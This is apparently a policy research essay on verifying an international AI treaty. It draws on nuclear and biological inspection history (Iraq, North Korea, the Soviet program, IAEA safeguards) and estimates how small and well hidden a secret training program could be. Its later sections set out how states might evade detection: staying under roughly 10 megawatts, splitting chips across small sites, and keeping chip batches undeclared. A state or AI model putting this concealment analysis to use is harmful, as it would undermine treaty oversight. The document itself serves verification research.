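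Scientists can also reveal a secret program when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, Flerov concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build its own bomb. He reached this conclusion without access to any foreign laboratory. A drop in publication would be harder to interpret in AI, where companies already leave much of their research unpublished.

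Automation will make missing experts a less useful sign of a hidden program. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement enters into force. Once AI systems can do the research alone, a secret program will still need chips, but it can copy a model instead of recruiting experts whose absence observers might notice.

Unexplained methods are another possible trace of a hidden program. Observers who have followed a team's experiments know roughly which failures led to which ideas. If a researcher produces a training method that works the first time, with no experiments behind it, the observers can ask where it came from. People running a secret program might take this risk if they needed a large monitored cluster. But if they have enough chips of their own, they never have to bring the method back into monitored work, and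 Scher acknowledges that code reviews cannot rule out that case.

Observers might also count only 900 chips where delivery records show 1,000, and the laboratory might say the other 100 broke down. The observers can ask to see the broken chips. If all 100 were in fact working H100s at another site, they would make a cluster six times larger than the draft treaty allows outside declared facilities. This check works only for chips in the laboratory's records. If the host bought a separate batch and never declared it, the observers would find no discrepancy.

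The host decides what to declare, but it cannot plausibly omit a famous company or a data center that appears in satellite photographs. It can leave out only what other governments don't already know about, so its freedom to hide a program depends mostly on how good their other sources are.

### What a government shows by hosting observers

Agreeing to host observers might itself be a sign of good faith. By the same theorem, if 90% of honest states would accept observers but only 60% of cheating states would, acceptance lowers the estimated probability that a state is cheating from 20% to 14.3%. A clean report with a 5% detection probability lowers it by only 0.8 percentage points. If cheating states accept as readily as honest ones, the estimate stays at 20%.

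A state's agreement to host observers is informative only if hosting is riskier for a cheater than for an honest state. Any host risks losing commercial and military secrets, but a cheater also risks exposure. That added risk is large only if the cheating involves the declared laboratory. A state with a completely separate secret program therefore takes on little more risk than an honest state does by hosting observers, and it has more to gain from looking cooperative.

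A refusal may be more revealing. With the figures above, it would raise the estimate from 20% to 50%. Baker and colleagues note that verifiers could presume an uncooperative party is hiding a serious violation, as in nuclear nonproliferation, and that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation. Honest states would then find it harder to refuse for innocent reasons, such as fear of espionage. But cheaters would also have a stronger reason to accept, which would make acceptance less informative. If a treaty obliges every party to host observers, nearly all will, and acceptance will no longer distinguish honest states from cheaters.

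### Whether a shared laboratory would absorb scarce staff

Joint staffing might also make a hidden program less likely to start. If a country had 300 people who could lead frontier training work and 250 of them worked in the declared laboratory, a secret program could recruit from the other 50 or take people whose departure observers might notice. The shared laboratory would lower p in the formula, the probability that a hidden program starts, even if it left d unchanged.

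This seems plausible as long as specialists are scarce and free to choose. Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier AI research would cut the total effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. A good legal job would give specialists another reason to obey the law, but it would do less to stop a government from secretly ordering its own citizens to work on a hidden program.

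A shared laboratory also trains people. An engineer who spends three years there learning from foreign colleagues leaves with skills that a secret program could use. In a country with few specialists, this effect could be larger than the drain on recruitment.

### How observers can push cheating out of sight

A determined cheater can respond to observers by moving prohibited work to a hidden site. Suppose a state has a 10% chance of diverting its declared laboratory to prohibited work, a 10% chance of starting a hidden program and, for simplicity, no chance of doing both. Observers then arrive and make diversion too risky. In half the cases where the state would have diverted the laboratory, it gives up, and in the other half it starts a hidden program instead.

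| | Diversion | Hidden program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without observers | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| With observers | 0% | 15% | 15% |

The total risk falls by a quarter, but all of the remaining risk is now in places the observers cannot see. The reduction comes entirely from their presence. If they have no chance of detecting a hidden program, their clean report leaves the estimate at 15%. A government that tracked only violations in declared laboratories would see that risk fall from 10% to zero and might think the problem was solved.

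Whether observers reduce the expected harm depends on how harmful a hidden program is compared with diversion. If a hidden program does h times as much harm, the expected harm is proportional to 10 + 10h without observers and 15h with them, so observers reduce it as long as h is less than 2. If the state turned to a hidden program in only one case in five, observers would reduce the expected harm as long as h was less than 5.

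We might expect h to be low, because a hidden program would probably have fewer chips and experts than the declared laboratory and would spend much of its effort on staying hidden. But it might run for years before anyone discovered it, and no outsider would be there to notice if it built a dangerous model. I invented my figures for how many cheaters give up, and nobody has data on this for AI.

### False reassurance

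A clean report could do harm if political leaders took "the observers found no violation" to mean that there was none. They might cut the intelligence budget or stop pressing for access to suspicious sites. If these changes reduced detection by more than the observers improved it, the government would know less about hidden programs than it did before it sent observers.

Baker assumes that governments will probably recognize a weak verification system, because experts scrutinize important ones closely. That is a reason to worry less about this, but the nuclear record only partly supports it. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections, and by Baker's account this failure drove policymakers to strengthen the system greatly. Even if specialists understood the weakness beforehand, that was not enough to get it fixed.

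A more practical remedy is for observers to state the limits of what they found. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this every year. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and access to more locations. For 75 of these states, the agency concluded that *all* nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. For another 61, it reached that conclusion only for *declared* material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material or activities. It also limited its conclusion to declared material for 31 states without an additional protocol, and drew no conclusion for 15 states with outdated agreements.

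The agency is willing to withhold even the narrower finding. In a letter of January 29, 2026, it warned Iran that without declarations and access it could not rule out that declared material had gone to other uses (IAEA, 2026). The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the agency drew no conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities.

Observers in AI laboratories could follow this example. In their report, they could name the laboratory and the dates, list the records they read and the requests the host turned down, and state that they had no means of looking for undeclared sites. They could also estimate their chance of catching each kind of violation. In the IAEA's terms, this would be a finding about declared work only, since a finding about all work would need evidence from outside the laboratory.

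Candor about the limits of observation has a drawback, however. Baker argues that weak verification deters states less and gives them more reason to cheat before others do. If observers repeat every year that they cannot rule out a hidden program, a nervous government may cite their words when it starts its own. Vaguer wording would probably not prevent this, since a government that nervous could work out for itself what observers in a rival's laboratory could not see.

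## What weapons inspectors found and missed outside declared sites

Some governments have declared part of their nuclear or biological work to weapons inspectors and hidden the rest. Whether inspectors discovered the hidden work depended largely on whether it had left measurable traces in places they could enter.

### Iraq: a weapons program on the same site

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Iraq had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to put all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, a system of accounts, measurements and inspections. Its main nuclear research center was at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews published by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), former inspectors describe hundreds of buildings there behind an earth bank more than 30 meters high. Before 1991, inspectors had access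 to four places at the site: two reactors, a fuel store and a small fuel fabrication plant. They came twice a year, in April and November, so Iraq could use even those buildings for other work between visits.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. They found nuclear activities at 30 sites, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2002), although Iraq had declared nuclear material at only one. Much of the secret development work took place at that declared site, Tuwaitha, in an area the inspectors had never entered. The Washington Institute puts the program's cost at $10–15 billion and its staff at about 20,000. Dillon and Baute's *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* gives the cost only as more than $3 billion. Iraq was building two plants to enrich uranium, which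 together could have produced enough for about one bomb a year.

The IAEA had reported no problems because its reports covered only declared material. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) quotes the agency's statement for 1986, which reported no sign that anyone had diverted a significant amount of safeguarded material and concluded that this material had remained in peaceful use. For Iraq, that was probably true. When inspectors returned in May 1991, the highly enriched fuel for the research reactors still appeared to be intact. The secret program was designed to enrich natural uranium that Iraq had mined or bought abroad, so it left no gap in the fuel accounts.

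After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash program to make a first bomb from its declared reactor fuel. It admitted this only in 1995. A state with a hidden AI program might similarly seize its declared clusters once speed mattered more than secrecy. Embedded observers would notice the seizure much sooner than inspectors who came every six months, though perhaps not soon enough for anyone to stop it.

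The IAEA had known for years that a state might build a completely separate program. Carlson and colleagues explain that the agency did little about this because it thought that its inspectors would have nothing to observe, that no state would let foreign inspectors roam its territory, and that governments with spies and satellites would pass on what they knew. Baker adds that negotiators expected most states to find a self-contained nuclear fuel cycle too difficult to build. The expectation that governments would share intelligence failed badly in Iraq. Jacques Baute, who later led the agency's Iraq team, says in the PNNL interviews that some intelligence services knew Iraq was trying to buy enrichment equipment. But the agency's governing board had long held that its staff should not use information that only some states could provide.

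Even with unlimited access, inspectors did not find everything quickly. During the first inspection of 1991, a group visited Tarmiya, the more advanced of the two enrichment plants, and came back thinking it was a chemical plant unrelated to nuclear work. An American veteran of the Manhattan Project then looked at their photographs and recognized the layout from the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

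From August 1994 the IAEA kept inspectors in Iraq almost continuously. A year later they still did not know how far Iraq had got in designing a bomb, or exactly where it had done its work on centrifuges (fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium). They found out after Hussein Kamel, the minister in charge of the program, fled the country in August 1995 and Iraq hurried to release documents. This is a discouraging precedent for embedded observers, because these inspectors had far stronger rights than any AI treaty is likely to grant. But their task was harder in one respect than observing an active program, which would have kept producing new evidence, because they were reconstructing one that had largely stopped.

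### North Korea: plutonium that revealed its age

North Korea is the main case in which inspectors at declared sites learned something about what a state had left out. In its first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, it reported that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, from a few damaged fuel rods. It said it had done this in a single campaign in 1990, at a plant it called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

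Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians handle purified plutonium. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, explains what the samples revealed. Plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241. Purification removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. Because half of any plutonium-241 decays in about 14.3 years, the ratio of the two after *t* years is roughly:

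americium-241 / plutonium-241 ≈ e^(0.0485*t*) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5% one year after purification, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had purified all its plutonium in one campaign, every sample should have given about the same age. Instead, the analyses pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

A second test compared the plutonium with the waste. The two contained different proportions of plutonium isotopes, but the proportions should have matched if both had come from the same fuel rods. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that don't fit.

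These measurements showed that the declaration was incomplete, but not how much plutonium was missing from it. North Korea might have separated a few tens of extra grams from research reactor fuel, or several kilograms from its larger reactor. Albright reports that intelligence and inspection information together suggested 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two bombs.

To settle the question, the IAEA asked to examine two suspected waste sites. Inspectors had visited one of them in September 1992 and seen a one-story building. Satellite photographs they received later showed that the building had once had two stories, and that someone had since piled earth around the lower one. North Korea refused to let them examine the basement. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance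 on April 1, 1993. The dispute was still unresolved in December 2002, when North Korea told the inspectors to leave. A month later it announced its withdrawal from the NPT (IAEA (2022)).

Inspectors exposed the false declaration within months, partly because the undeclared campaigns had taken place in a declared plant and partly because North Korea did not know how much a wipe sample could reveal. The PNNL interviewees recall that, because the technique was so new, North Korea allowed the sampling before any rule required it. The next government to cheat would know more about the technique and be better prepared for it.

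### Whether AI research leaves a comparable trace

North Korea could falsify its records, but inspectors could check them against the decay of its plutonium, which it could not alter. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, and the numbers do not show when they were computed. Its owner can copy the file perfectly or delete it. A laboratory that carried out three training runs and declared one could delete the files from the other two, and a later visitor would find no physical residue.

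Verifiers could create partial substitutes. If a laboratory had to keep its training data and regular checkpoints, inspectors could repeat a short stretch of training and see whether they got the next checkpoint. Like the mismatched plutonium, a clear mismatch would show that the laboratory's account was false without showing what had happened. Baker also mentions chips that keep a tamper-evident log of their activity, which would make it harder to hide an undeclared job on a declared cluster. But both measures have to be in place before the cheating starts, and neither covers chips that inspectors don't know about.

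Work done at a hidden site would be harder still to trace from a declared laboratory. A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up some of its habits, so observers might occasionally find that a declared model had learned from an undeclared one. But a training method is an idea, and code that uses it carries no physical mark of where the method came from. North Korea is therefore a fairly good precedent for catching secret experiments on a declared cluster, but a poor one for finding a separate data center on a military base.

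### The Soviet biological program: research with two possible purposes

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents of types and in quantities that cannot be justified for protective or other peaceful purposes, which leaves vaccine research and defensive work legal. It did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons program, which employed tens of thousands of people. It ran part of the program through Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian enterprise.

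In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described its biological weapons work. The British and American governments privately pressed Moscow, and in January 1991 a joint team of their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw large fermentation equipment and chambers for testing how germs spread through the air. At one institute a staff member mentioned work on smallpox, which more senior officials then denied. The hosts said everything was for vaccines and defense. The visitors left deeply suspicious but had no proof.

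Such equipment is ambiguous evidence because a defensive program might need it too. Suppose that, after hearing Pasechnik, an official thinks an institute is equally likely to be doing weapons work or defensive work. If an aerosol chamber is three times as likely to turn up in a weapons institute as in a defensive one, seeing one raises the probability of weapons work from 50% to 75%. These figures are invented, but most people would want to be more certain than that before accusing a nuclear power of breaking a treaty. A second suspicious item might add little, since a large defensive program could explain both. Observers in an AI laboratory would have the same difficulty with a set of training tasks that could be used either for safety research or to make a model more capable.

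A Soviet delegation that made a return visit to American sites in December 1991 included Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who had helped prepare the Soviet institutes for Western visitors. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek wrote that the trip convinced him the United States had no offensive program, but that officials in Moscow still wanted a report saying it did. Findings can be distorted by the government that sends the observers as well as by the one that hosts them.

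Confirmation of the program came from people who knew about it rather than from inspectors. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992, and Alibek emigrated to the United States the same year and described it in detail. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to further reciprocal visits. The visits lapsed in the mid-1990s amid disputes over access, and the Western teams never got into Russia's military biological laboratories.

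Embedded observers would probably do better than the 1991 visitors, who had only a few days at institutes that had rehearsed for their visit. But the visitors knew which institutes to ask about only because an insider had told them.

### Correctness, completeness and the reforms after Iraq

The terms "correctness" and "completeness" date from this period. One of the PNNL interviewers remembers a long discussion in Blix's office, where the group decided that a correct declaration was not automatically a complete one. To call a declaration complete, the agency also had to establish that the state had diverted nothing and had no undeclared material or activities. The legal duty was older, because the model safeguards agreement of 1972 already covered *all* of a state's nuclear material, but the agency lacked a way to check.

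The IAEA faced an early test when South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 and presented hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium. The agency had to work out whether that was all of it. The enrichment plant had kept detailed operating records for 15 years, and outside experts dated their ink and paper. Richard Hooper, an IAEA statistician, and his colleagues used the records to reconstruct the plant's output with hand calculators, and Hooper reached an estimate before learning what South Africa had declared. In 1993 South Africa admitted that it had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them, and the agency could check that account as well.

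This worked because South Africa wanted it to, and it opened its records, made its scientists available and let inspectors go wherever they asked. Hooper never doubted the records because they were full of the operators' personal quirks, which seemed impossible to fake. An AI company's digital logs would deserve less trust, since a language model could write years of plausible entries, quirks included. A verifier would therefore need to secure the logs as the company produced them.

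In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, which Hooper managed. It was named for the plan to finish within two years, before a major NPT conference in 1995. The first part used powers the agency already had, such as taking environmental samples at declared sites and arriving unannounced. The second part needed new legal authority, so in 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol, which each state can add to its existing agreement.

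| | Standard safeguards agreement | With an additional protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | Also uranium mines, nuclear waste, related research, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment |
| Where inspectors routinely go | Agreed points in declared facilities | Also, at short notice, any building on a nuclear site and the other declared locations |
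| What they can do elsewhere | Request a special inspection | Also take environmental samples at places the agency names, with some exceptions |
| Strongest finding | Declared material stayed in peaceful use | *All* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |

The IAEA generally does not use special inspections, despite their apparent power. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, counts only two minor exceptions, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Demanding a special inspection amounts to an accusation and may start a crisis. The Additional Protocol makes wider access more routine. The IAEA believes that with such authority in 1991 it would have prevented most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraq. Baute warns against describing the protocol as access "anytime, anywhere". A state that cannot provide access to a particular place may offer another way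 to answer the agency's question.

### What a finding of completeness requires

The strongest finding in the table is known as the broader conclusion. To reach it, the agency must find no sign that a state has diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. This can take several years. Writing for the IAEA (2003), Hooper listed the checks behind the second half. Analysts ask, for example, whether:

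- samples from declared sites match the work the state says it does there;
- the state's uranium production, imports and stocks fit what its declared program would use;
- its research fits its stated plans;
- they have examined every plausible route to weapons material;
- anyone has explained each serious inconsistency.

Most of the work of detecting undeclared weapons activity consists of comparing sources. Some of the evidence comes from inspectors, and much of the rest comes from trade records, scientific papers, satellite images and other governments. An AI verifier that relied only on embedded observers would have little to compare their reports with.

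States have adopted the protocol slowly. It was in force in only 32 states by April 2003 and in 136 by May 2020. By then, 54 of the 63 states with nuclear facilities and a comprehensive agreement had it in force. Argentina and Brazil, which both enrich uranium, have never accepted it.

Even with more access, establishing that a state's declarations are complete has been slow. Baker notes that for 2021 the agency was still evaluating 60 (45%) of the 132 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. By 2024, 62 of 137 such states, again about 45%, still lacked the broader conclusion.

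Once the agency has reached the broader conclusion, it can relax some inspections of declared material. It used to check spent reactor fuel every three months, because a state with a secret processing plant could quickly extract the plutonium. If the agency is confident that no such plant exists, a yearly check is enough. Similarly, an AI training method leaked from a declared laboratory is much less dangerous if the state has no hidden chips to run it on, so better evidence about hidden clusters would also somewhat reduce the demands on observers.

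### How well verification has worked overall

Baker's 2023 review covers nuclear nonproliferation agreements, arms limitation agreements between Washington and Moscow, and nuclear test bans. In each category, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure. Earlier, weaker systems did worse. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under standard safeguards agreements without the IAEA noticing.

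By contrast, Baker found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under these agreements in about 50 years. Iraq's crash program is a partial exception, since it had begun preparing to divert material when the war interrupted it. The contrast is consistent with inspectors deterring cheating where they work and pushing some of it elsewhere, but it doesn't prove this, because a state might prefer a separate plant for other reasons, such as producing more material.

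The Additional Protocol's record is encouraging but limited. Apart from undeclared activities in Iran, which inspectors detected, Baker knows of no state that pursued nuclear weapons with a protocol in force. The protocol may deter cheating, or states with something to hide may avoid it.

Any such review also misses programs that stayed secret. Baker thinks there are probably few of these, because nuclear weapons can't deter anyone or bring prestige unless others know about them. Of the ten states that have acquired them, only Israel and South Africa were slow to say so. We should be less confident that secret AI programs are rare, because a government could use a model for espionage or weapons design without revealing it, and might gain more that way.

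### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on uranium and plutonium, which are rare, radioactive, and the hardest parts of a bomb to obtain. AI chips are the nearest equivalent. Baker applies the lessons of nuclear inspection only to AI work that needs thousands of specialized chips, because algorithms and data are harder to track. Those lessons therefore do not extend to small experiments with new training methods.

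The strictest nuclear inspections apply to states that have no nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers recognized by the NPT choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection and can withdraw them. An AI agreement would have to inspect the United States and China, the two countries best able to refuse. Iraq granted full access only because it had lost a war, and Baute doubts that any state would agree to such access by treaty.

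Washington and Moscow accepted each other's inspectors under their missile treaties, which makes those treaties a closer political match for AI verification. But the inspectors went only to declared facilities, and each side relied on satellites and other intelligence to look for anything hidden. That was reasonable for missiles because a state has to test them in flight, where others can track them, whereas an AI training run can take place entirely indoors.

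Governments may also have less time to learn from mistakes with AI. Iraq's program ran for years without producing a bomb, and the IAEA then had six years to negotiate better rules. A hidden AI program that already had enough chips might need only months to train a prohibited model. Baker recommends that governments set up a limited verification system early, with legal powers flexible enough that they can close its gaps quickly once they have the political will.

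## How small a hidden AI program can be and what would reveal it

The number of chips a hidden AI program needs depends on its goal. A few people can test a new training method on a handful of chips. Confirming that the method still works on bigger models may take hundreds or thousands, and training a model to rival the best in the world takes tens of thousands. Other governments have a good chance of spotting a site with tens of thousands of chips from space, but a room with eight chips looks like any other room from outside.

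### Trying out research ideas

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated how much computation went into inventing the methods behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett chose these models partly because their developers had described the training in detail. The 36 innovations Barnett listed are all in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For each one, Barnett went to the paper that introduced it, added up the operations for every model the researchers trained, and noted the combined speed of the researchers' chips.

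About half of the innovations could have been made with eight H100s or fewer. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows anyone to keep up to 16 undeclared, so nobody would have to report a cluster of eight, even if the research done on it were illegal.

"Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP for all its experiments, on a single machine with eight older chips. Together those chips had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100, which could repeat all the experiments in about 28 hours at 40% of its peak speed.

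Other methods need a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a way of splitting the training of a large model across many chips, took a negligible number of operations to develop, but its inventors tested it on hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. A quarter of the innovations on Barnett's list used a negligible number of operations. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a whole model to check the result.

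These estimates leave out most failed experiments, which papers rarely report, and the earlier research that the papers build on. Later teams may also have spent much more checking that a method works in large models. Barnett could not include the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and he left out post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent.

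Failed experiments, though, would mostly make a hidden program take longer rather than need more chips. Even if the transformer's inventors used 100 times as much computing as their paper reports, eight H100s could do the work in about two weeks. As Barnett acknowledges, there is also a bias in the other direction, because these researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to economize. A team with few chips would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

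Among innovations that used a significant amount of computing, the number of operations behind each one grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the speed of the hardware by about 2.1. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will involve about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. The draft treaty limits a single training run to the same number of FLOP, and Barnett thinks restrictions at that level might slow research. But a site with 1,000 H100s would still be small enough for satellites to miss.

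### Confirming that an idea works at scale

An idea that works in a small model may help much more or much less in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured this using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the computing needed for a given result. If an old method needs 100 units of computing and a new one needs 10 for the same result, the gain is tenfold.

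They trained small transformers and small LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, a common language model design before the transformer) at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a modern transformer to reach a fairly easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimate that the gap was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 models. Most of the other improvements they tested, such as better ways of normalizing the signals inside a network, gave small gains that did not grow with scale.

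An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales and about a 3,360-fold gain at the scale of 2023 models. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the 3,360-fold gain came from the switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing computing between model size and training data.

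The history of that rule shows how small experiments can mislead. In 2020 a group led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most extra computing into larger models. In 2022 the researchers who trained the Chinchilla model found that model size and data should grow equally. Later work traced the 2020 error partly to the small models in the original experiments. The two rules are about equally efficient within the range Kaplan's group tested, and they differ only for larger models. A hidden team with a few chips could have compared the two rules and found little reason to prefer either.

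This handicaps a small program, but it's hard to say by how much. The biggest transformers in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The trend lines begin at 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 can do in about 25 seconds. Even a 16-chip cluster could run far larger experiments than these, so any estimate of what it would lose relies on extrapolation. The transformer was already eight times better at the easier target, and a small team could notice a difference that large.

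A hidden program can also avoid most large experiments by copying methods that declared laboratories have already confirmed. It would need to run its own large experiments mainly to test its own new ideas.

### Training a frontier model

According to Barnett, developers trained the leading models of 2025 with 10 to 100 times as much computing as he projects for a typical innovation in 2028. That implies 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP for a training run.

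The table below shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, and to reach 10^26 FLOP. It assumes that the chips run at 40% of peak speed and that each needs about one kilowatt, including its share of the surrounding equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 80 years |
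| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 1 month |

A program with 1,000 chips could therefore break the draft treaty's limit in a month, although it could not match the largest runs of 2025 in any reasonable time. Better algorithms would change this by reducing the computation a given model requires. At the threefold yearly saving that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that took 10^26 FLOP would take only 10^24 after about four years. But Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the most valuable improvements work best at large scale. If so, a small program would benefit more slowly than that average rate implies.

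More efficient chips also make a hidden program easier to conceal, because satellites and electricity meters detect heat and power use rather than computing. If a new chip does twice as much work per watt as an H100, a 10-megawatt site can hold the computing power of 20,000 H100s instead of 10,000. A verifier that can reliably find sites only down to 10 megawatts will therefore miss more computing each year as chips improve.

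### What satellites can see

Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment is usually the building's most distinctive feature. Koopmanschap and Barten compare what an observer could see at data centers of several sizes if the owner made no attempt to hide them.

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters but has to shed about 10 megawatts of heat, usually with rows of tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so an array of them beside such a small building looks unusual.

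A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units and doesn't look distinctive from outside. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, but those pictures show the same walls and roofs, and the aircraft and drones need permission to fly over the country.

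Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10 megawatts are mostly detectable and that detection becomes much harder below that. The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers. The classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one, but the sample included only four smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

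Detection could start to fail anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, because the sample included no sites in that range. The four misses also don't prove that small sites are invisible. A classifier that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure rests on this single analysis, which shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts but doesn't establish a lower limit. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

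The change in cooling equipment is stronger evidence, independent of the classifier, that detection gets harder somewhere around this size. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so smaller sites tend to lack the feature that stands out most in a photograph.

### What power records can add

Electricity records could help investigators find a cluster in a building that looks ordinary. Most offices and shops use much less power at night, while a cluster in constant use draws nearly the same amount around the clock. Investigators could search a utility's records for customers with large, steady demand.

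Many lawful customers have flat demand too. At 10 megawatts, they include aluminum smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some using hundreds of megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 ordinary data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low. The estimate for data centers above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000. Millions of other commercial customers are also that size, including many with refrigeration or equipment that runs all night.

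Every search method produces false leads, and the number of false leads grows with the number of candidate sites. If investigators had 1,000 candidates of about 10 megawatts and wrongly suspected 2% of them, they would have 20 innocent sites to look into, which they could probably manage. With 20,000 smaller candidates and the same error rate, they would have 400. Each one might require a delicate request to another government, and a hidden program that blended in perfectly would still not show up in the records.

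Satellite images and power records together should narrow the search more than either alone, since a building that looks like a warehouse may use far too much electricity for one. But a foreign government needs the utility's help to read the records, and a state running a secret program may control the utility or generate its own power. Vibration and noise sensors have to be near the site, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for finding a site to suspect.

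### When the owner hides the site

A state that broke an AI treaty would presumably try to conceal the evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that if it did, nobody could confidently rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site of 100,000 would be hard but not impossible to hide. They also say this range is very uncertain because researchers have barely studied concealment.

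If they are right, the range covers the clusters that developers used for the leading models of 2025. A hidden program might then be able to train a model of that scale. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take one to ten months.

The chips for such a site could plausibly exist outside official records. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. But smuggled chips may be scattered among many owners, and to form a working cluster, a government would have to collect them, connect them and keep them running without attracting attention.

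*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found that undersea data centers are a comparatively unlikely way to evade a treaty, partly because large training runs need constant hands-on maintenance, but that the risk is not zero.

A program might also spread its chips over several small sites. Ten sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each would together have as much computing power as one 10-megawatt data center, and satellites might find none of them. Training one large model across distant sites is slower and more complicated than in one building, because the chips must exchange so much data. Better methods for training across sites, which the draft treaty restricts, would weaken satellite detection considerably.

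### How many people it would take

Iraq's secret nuclear program employed about 20,000 people by one estimate, many of them needed to make or enrich uranium. An AI program that already had its chips would have no similar material to produce. It would still need researchers, engineers to write and run the code, technicians to replace failed parts, and people to handle security and supplies. Nobody has published a good estimate of the smallest workable team, and its size would depend heavily on the program's aim. A few researchers could work on training methods with eight chips, while a site with 50,000 chips would need many technicians even if it did no original research.

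AI systems are reducing the number of researchers and engineers that a hidden program would need. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI how many agents, or AI systems that carry out extended work by themselves, the world's new chips could run. The chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. They project chip production from expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which is in short supply.

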